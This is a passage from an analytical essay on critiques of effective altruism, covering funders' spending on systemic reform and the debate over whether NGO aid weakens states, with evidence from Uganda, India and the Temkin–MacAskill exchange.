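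Crary's evidence comes from Animal Charity Evaluators, which ranks animal charities as GiveWell ranks those that help people. In 2019 it gave nine organisations one of its two highest ratings. By Crary's count, eight of them dealt with farmed animals. Six of these mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and two aimed more at transforming the system. But the evaluator explained that it was more confident about the short-term effects of welfare reforms than about the long-term effects of systemic change. Côté and Steuwer would predict the same ratings from the evaluator's methods alone, so the ratings do not show that its moral theory is to blame.

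Crary also relies on effects in her own argument. She writes that welfare reforms might hasten the end of factory farming or help it to survive, and that only campaigners who understand its economic causes can be more than accidentally effective. Finding out which they do would require studying the reforms' consequences. Effective altruists could accept part of her objection by counting justice as a value in itself, as Côté and Steuwer do. They could not accept her claim that good outcomes have no common ranking, but a donor who does accept it still has to choose between an animal sanctuary and a campaign against factory farms.

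### What the funders pay for

Luke Muehlhauser replied under Kuhn's post that the movement had already begun to fund reform. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy had programmes on criminal justice, immigration and macroeconomic policy, though they were "just getting off the ground". It also wanted to investigate structural interventions on global poverty but had decided it lacked the staff. Around the same time, other defenders pointed to effective altruists who lobbied for animal welfare laws or advised British officials on aid.

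In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, had directed over $1 billion that year. He listed among its greatest successes health grants that had saved more than 100,000 lives and support for the American movement to relax limits on housebuilding. A few small grants in the 2010s made Coefficient the largest funder of that movement, which has since helped win major reforms in New York and California. Berger expects these reforms to allow hundreds of thousands of new homes. Effective altruists can therefore recognise a promising reform early, when few others will pay for it.

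Berger also wrote that his organisation had historically worked in a "marginalist" mode, trying to ensure that an extra dollar would do equal good wherever it went. He now wants to focus less on such comparisons. Many of the best grants, he wrote, became possible only after staff had recruited a founder or in effect created an organisation, so there had been nothing to compare beforehand. Although his main reason is that Coefficient Giving has more money to spend, the change would answer part of Côté and Steuwer's complaint. He also sees a drawback, because a funder that will pay for anything cost-effective is less likely to impose its own strategy on the people it supports.

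Direct aid still receives very large sums. Coefficient Giving first committed $175 million for 2026 to programmes that GiveWell recommends, then raised this to $1 billion in what it describes as a one-off surge. Its Abundance and Growth Fund, which builds on its work in housing and innovation policy, has a budget of $120 million over three years, according to the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*. That is about $40 million a year, or 4% of the 2026 commitment, though the fund is only one of several places where Coefficient pays for policy work. Coefficient also supports efforts to reduce lead exposure and air pollution.

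GiveWell directed $427 million in the year to January 2026, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. Malaria received 39% of this and vaccination 12%, while programmes to raise the incomes of very poor people received 3%. For the first time, most of the money (71%) went to programmes other than its top charities. Some of those grants promote policy change, but others pay for malnutrition treatment, iron supplements and clean water, so the 71% does not measure institutional work. GiveWell attributes the shift to what its top charities needed that year. It also made $53 million in emergency grants after governments cut foreign aid, and about $3 million of that (6%) went to strengthening health systems.

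Such categories often combine direct aid with reform. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) describes over $400 million in grants, which supported both sickle cell tests and campaigns that won better conditions for hundreds of millions of European chickens. Coefficient Giving has also publicised the work of a group that promotes bans on highly toxic pesticides, which it thinks could prevent over 100,000 deaths a year. Such bans are institutional change, but spending on them could reasonably be classified under health.

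Even an exact breakdown of spending would not show whether effective altruists neglect reform. A campaign may need much less money than a national supply of bed nets, as the early housing grants suggest, so a small share could be right. The funders' estimates of what reform achieves also depend on judgement, as Srinivasan predicted. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it has to make assumptions about how often policy grants succeed and that GiveWell might be more sceptical of them.

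The figures show that effective altruists do fund political work. But they are a weaker answer to Srinivasan and Herzog, because those critics had in mind the institutions that keep people poor across the world, and cheaper housing in California mostly helps people in a rich country. Giving What We Can's *Go big or go home* concedes that systemic change is "less prominent" than other subjects in the movement's discussions. Coefficient Giving has now set up a Global Growth Fund and hired Justin Sandefur, from the Center for Global Development, to lead it. Berger wrote that he was excited to be "(finally) doing more to accelerate economic growth", ten years after Muehlhauser explained that the organisation lacked the staff to investigate structural causes of poverty.

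## The economists' objection and the evidence on aid and states

In 2015 two economists and a political scientist argued that the clinics, schools and medicines donors already pay for may weaken the governments poor people depend on. McMahan found this objection forceful, and Coefficient Giving could spend ten times as much on policy work without answering it.

### Acemoglu and Deaton

In his response to Singer in the Boston Review, Daron Acemoglu compared charities to vigilantes. People may welcome vigilantes at first, but nobody checks their power, and the people they protect may start to wonder why they should pay for police. Acemoglu thought something similar could happen when outsiders take over a service such as health care. It may become harder to persuade citizens to trust or monitor the state, and the state may struggle to develop its capacity in other areas. He mentioned Pakistan,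 Nigeria and Haiti, where relations between state and society are already strained.

Acemoglu also doubted that anyone could account for this when estimating cost-effectiveness. Economic development is the best way to lift millions of people out of poverty, so a charity's full value depends partly on its effect on development, which he considers essentially impossible to measure. He conceded that none of his objections would have much force if effective altruists remained "a small, marginal tribe". The movement is no longer marginal, but its total spending matters less to his argument than the share of any one country's services it pays for.

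Deaton, who won the Nobel prize in economics that October, wrote in the same forum that development is "neither a financial nor a technical problem but a political problem". In his view, children in poor countries die because governments care little about their health systems and because people have good reason to distrust those governments. Large amounts of aid can make this worse by giving rulers the means to ignore their people. His example was Rwanda, where President Paul Kagame provided health care for mothers and children and became a favourite of donors. Deaton accused him of "farming" Rwandan children, allowing more of them to live in exchange for support for an oppressive regime. He advised students who wanted to help to go to Washington or London and campaign against the arms trade and tariffs that hurt African farmers, or to move to Africa and become citizens there.

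Deaton had made a longer case in a chapter of *The Great Escape* (2013). An Independent Institute review describes his attack on the "aid illusion", the belief that rich people could end global poverty by giving more money to poor people. Ending poverty, he writes, is "nothing like fixing a broken car or pulling a drowning child" from a pond. Yet the book credits health campaigns with saving millions of lives and makes a case for health aid, which includes bed nets and vaccines. His Rwandan example is also about health care, so the book and the forum response lead to different conclusions about the programmes effective altruists favour most.

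### Clough on who gets left behind

McMahan cites Clough as an economist, but according to Northeastern University's profile, *Emily Clough*, her doctorate from Harvard was in government. She finished it in 2017 and was still working on it when his essay appeared. The accepted manuscript of his essay also leaves "political" out of the title of her article.

Clough's article *Effective altruism's political blind spot* appeared in the Boston Review on 14 July 2015, separately from the forum. She argued that charities running services alongside a state's own can undermine democratic accountability and leave the most disadvantaged people with worse state services, and that randomized controlled trials often overlook these effects.

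Her doctoral dissertation, *Exit, Voice, and Resources* (2017), explains how the damage could happen. An NGO opens a school near a government school, and some families move their children. The government school's teachers then face less pressure from parents. If the families who left were the ones who used to complain, the children who stay, who are likely to be the poorest, get a worse education than before.

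Researchers running a trial can overlook the harm a charity does to people it doesn't serve, or even count that harm as part of the benefit. Suppose all 100 children in a village attend the government school and score 50 on a test. A charity opens a school with 20 places and assigns them by lottery. The winners' scores rise to 60, but the government school deteriorates and the other 80 children's scores fall to 45. Researchers who compare winners with losers will report a gain of 15 points, which includes the losers' 5-point decline, even though the village average has fallen from 50 to 48.

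Researchers could avoid this mistake by assigning the charity to whole villages and comparing them with villages it did not enter. But if a ministry responded by cutting its education budget everywhere, both groups would suffer equally and the comparison would again fail to reveal the harm. Clough proposed considering evidence other than trials and supporting advocacy groups that hold states to account.

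### McMahan's concession

In the last paragraph of *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, McMahan attributes three claims to development economists. Philanthropists working through NGOs have partly undermined the potentially more effective work of others, particularly representatives of states. The relief they provide can also keep discontent "at containable levels", which helps dictators preserve the institutions that keep people poor. And when foreigners supply what a government should be providing, a dictator may be able to spend the money he saves on weapons and soldiers. McMahan concludes that effective altruists can ignore many of their philosophical critics but should not ignore these "more serious empirical claims".

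McMahan is more confident in some of the three claims than in others. He writes that economists have "indicated ways" in which the first happens, and that the third "may" happen. He says they offer "strong evidence" only for the second, about discontent, but he gives no details of this evidence and cites only Clough's article and Deaton's book. The first claim in fact has better support than the second.

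### When an NGO hires the government's nurse

The clearest example of displacement comes from rural Uganda. Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2020), in *Foreign Aid and State Capacity*, found that when foreign aid arrived, the government provided less of the same kind of service, because the organisation delivering the aid often hired the government's worker. In some villages, people's access to any services and their well-being both got worse. This displacement did not depend on anyone losing interest in politics.

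This kind of harm depends on where a charity works and whom it hires. The same charity could do harm in a village that has a government worker and good in one that has none. It could also choose not to recruit government workers. A donor would need to ask about both location and hiring, because an estimate of lives saved per dollar will not include the loss of government workers unless someone has looked for it.

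Clough found a mixture of effects in India too. She spent 14 months in Rajasthan and Punjab comparing how education NGOs affected government schools. Where local officials and teachers cared about quality, they learned from the NGOs and the schools improved. Where they mainly sought money or favours for themselves, the NGOs had no effect or made things worse by drawing families away. Good government schools therefore tended to get better and bad ones worse. Because she chose her cases to explain differences, they show how these effects arise but not how common they are or whether the average NGO helps or harms the state.

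A school voucher lottery in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh partly tests what happens when families leave state schools. In 2008, households in five districts could enter the lottery, and winners could send a child to a private elementary school for four years. Davies (2017) later found that, among these households, access to private schools had not made people less political, though it had made them more comfortable with private companies providing services. This counts against the fear that people who leave state services withdraw from politics altogether. It does not rule out Clough's narrower mechanism, since parents can keep voting and attending rallies but stop complaining to teachers at the school their child has left.

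Some NGOs deliberately work through the state. Roving Bandit's *Effective Altruism, RCTs, NGOs, & the Government End-Game* (2015), a blog post from the month after the forum, pointed out that several Kenyan governors had approached GiveDirectly about running cash programmes in their counties. It also observed that both sides relied on anecdotes and theory, and called for quantitative evidence.

Clough has since studied one such partnership, and her results are discouraging. For *The Inadequacy of Resources Without Reform* (2018), she went to Punjab two years after an education NGO had finished a five-year programme in government schools. She interviewed 11 of the NGO's field staff and 11 officials who had run the programme, visited nine schools and spoke to seven teachers' unions. The NGO's training and materials achieved little until a senior official also began holding teachers to account.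 Learning then improved markedly. But the unions opposed the reforms, and the government reversed them in the year before a state election, after which the gains lasted only in schools with unusually motivated teachers.

The Punjab case complicates her original argument. The schools were failing because officials and teachers had little reason to do better, and politicians had reason to leave them alone. An NGO could not have changed that by staying away. The case supports her view that pressure on officials matters, but it also suggests that advocacy groups would have needed to defeat the teachers' unions at election time.

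### Dictators and their budgets

McMahan's second claim is true only if relief makes people less willing to resist their rulers and their resistance would probably have brought better government instead of a crackdown or another dictator. Deaton's account of Rwanda does not establish either condition. To know whether health aid kept Kagame in power, we would have to know what would have happened without it, and Deaton does not compare him with a similar ruler who received less.

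In Devpolicy's *Is it morally wrong to donate to NGOs?* (2023), Terence Wood, who studies aid at the Development Policy Centre in Australia, describes Deaton's argument as primarily theoretical. He cites a large body of regressions, experiments and qualitative studies on how aid affects governance, including democracy, trust in institutions, government spending and what citizens demand of their rulers. Different kinds of aid have different effects, but Wood concludes that overall the research does not fit the belief that aid, and NGO aid in particular, is likely to undermine government. He adds that people who are better off may be more able to hold politicians to account.

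Much of that research concerns aid from governments, which differs from NGO aid in size and destination. Wood calculates that from 2015 to 2019, official aid came to less than 10% of government revenue in more than half of the countries that received it. In Australia, donations to NGOs are about a quarter the size of government aid. If the same ratio held elsewhere, NGO donations would amount to less than 2.5% of government revenue in those countries. Official aid can also go straight to a treasury and let a ruler avoid taxing people, who might want something in return, whereas NGO aid goes to communities and families.

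These are good reasons to think that a small charity will not keep a dictator in office, but they are a weaker defence against Clough and the Ugandan study. An NGO that accounts for 1% of a country's budget can still employ the only health worker in a village. Wood's figure also implies that official aid exceeds 10% of revenue in a large minority of countries, and a donor looking for the greatest need will often end up giving in one of them.

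McMahan's second claim also faces a moral difficulty, which he does not discuss. If relief does prevent a useful revolt, a donor who withheld it for that reason would be relying on people's suffering, including their children's deaths, to make them angry enough to rebel. Many philosophers who reject utilitarianism would find this harder to justify than giving aid that happens to help a dictator. A donor could therefore accept the whole claim and still think she should send medicine.

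The third claim, about weapons, depends on how much a government would have spent without the aid. If a charity buys $1 million worth of nets in a country whose government would otherwise have bought $300,000 worth, the gift adds $700,000 worth of nets and frees $300,000, which a dictator could spend on soldiers. If the government would have bought no nets, the gift adds the full $1 million worth and frees nothing. The danger is greatest where the charity does least good, so a donor can reduce both problems by not paying for things the state would have bought. A government can save money on a clinic without receiving any aid itself, so Wood is too quick to argue that NGO aid is harmless because it does not go to governments.

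### Temkin and MacAskill

The philosopher Larry Temkin, who once championed giving to aid charities, took the economists' objection further than McMahan did. Influenced by Deaton, he came to think that people should stop donating to NGOs in the poorest and most aid-dependent countries, though he still supports humanitarian relief and some other aid. Wood, who had commented on a draft of Temkin's book, replied that stopping these donations would mean abandoning people in acute need because of very questionable beliefs.

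*Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism* (MacAskill 2019) had already responded to an earlier article in which Temkin set out these worries. MacAskill complained that Temkin relied almost entirely on one chapter of Deaton's book, and quoted Temkin's admission that he had not offered empirical evidence for his concerns. McMahan's concession, which rests on the same book and a magazine article, is open to a similar complaint. MacAskill also argued that the dispute about aid mostly concerns official aid for economic growth, while effective altruists mostly recommend NGOs that work on health. International aid paid for a third of smallpox eradication, which has saved over 60 million lives since 1980. In any case, he wrote, donors need to know about the best programmes they can find, and they can learn little about those from the average programme.

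MacAskill concedes that the Against Malaria Foundation's money to some extent replaces nets that others would have provided, and that the charity may draw skilled workers away from other jobs. GiveWell lowers its estimate of the charity's cost-effectiveness to allow for the replaced nets. The adjustment corrects the number of extra nets, but it treats the money other funders save as wasted, whereas McMahan worries that it might be spent on rifles. MacAskill can fairly reply that the funding shortfall for nets in Africa was hundreds of millions of dollars, and that some of the foundation's distributions would clearly not have happened without it.

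Temkin also suspects that aid creates what he calls an each-we dilemma, in which each donor does the best thing by supporting an effective charity but all of them together do more harm than good. MacAskill answers that if one gift does more good than harm, so will a million, unless the harm per gift rises as gifts accumulate, and he sees no reason why it should.

Acemoglu's argument offers a possible reason. One foreign clinic will hardly change how people regard their government, but many might. Suppose each clinic does 10 units of good, and the total harm to the state, in the same units, is the square of the number of clinics divided by ten. Ten clinics then do 100 units of good and 10 of harm, while a hundred clinics do 1,000 of each. A donor who counted both the good and the harm would face no dilemma. She would stop at fifty clinics, because each one after that does more harm than good.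 But a donor relying on a study done when there were ten clinics would keep building. Nobody knows whether harm to states grows like this. If it does, past results will make aid look safer than it is, and the error will grow as the movement grows.

Lechterman (2019), in *Being Good in a World of Uncertainty*, finds Temkin's criticisms convincing but blames the problems on a narrow idea of effectiveness. A diet of sugar looks nutritious if we measure only how energetic people feel soon after eating, and charities can likewise look effective if we ignore what they do to institutions. He argues that we should judge charities partly by their effects on institutions and pay for the research needed to measure those effects. He thinks even cash transfers threaten political participation, because people who can rely on foreign money have less reason to make demands on the state. He offers no data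 for this, and the Kenyan governors' interest in GiveDirectly suggests that a foreign programme can also give officials something to copy. More practically, he suggests that charities run projects as temporary demonstrations and then hand them over to local control.

MacAskill ends by pointing out that Singer's argument is about whether we may buy luxuries, and would still hold even if every development programme did more harm than good. Donors could still spend $10,000 on criminal justice reform and spare people an estimated 20 years of unnecessary imprisonment. This reply supports the duty to help, but not McMahan's claim that direct aid to the poorest is a good way to fulfil it.

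### If the treatment prolongs the war

The doctor in McMahan's analogy is blameless partly because treating the wounded does not prolong the war. Two pages later McMahan accepts that relief may help preserve the institutions that cause poverty, but he never returns to the analogy. A doctor whose patients go back to the front may be prolonging the war. Relief organisations sometimes face this problem in real wars, when they can reach hungry people only by giving some of the food to a militia.

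Suppose the doctor saves 100 soldiers, and the war lasts longer as a result and kills 50 other people. A utilitarian would count a net gain of 50 lives and tell him to continue. McMahan cannot assume that this settles the matter, because he insists that effective altruism does not depend on utilitarianism. On many other moral views, the 50 have a complaint even though more people were saved than killed, because nobody asked them to give up their lives for the doctor's patients.

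He could reply that the generals are responsible for those deaths, since they chose to go on fighting. This is a reasonable defence of a donor whose aid frees money for a dictator's army, because the dictator decides to buy the weapons. It works less well for the organisations in Uganda, because they hired the government's workers themselves, and villagers lost a service as a direct result. To keep the analogy, McMahan has to limit it to charities that do not take away help other people were already getting.

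The concession also affects his division of moral labour. He writes as if donors and reformers could work separately, but a reformer trying to rebuild a district health service needs the nurse the NGO has just hired, and needs parents who still care what happens at the government clinic.
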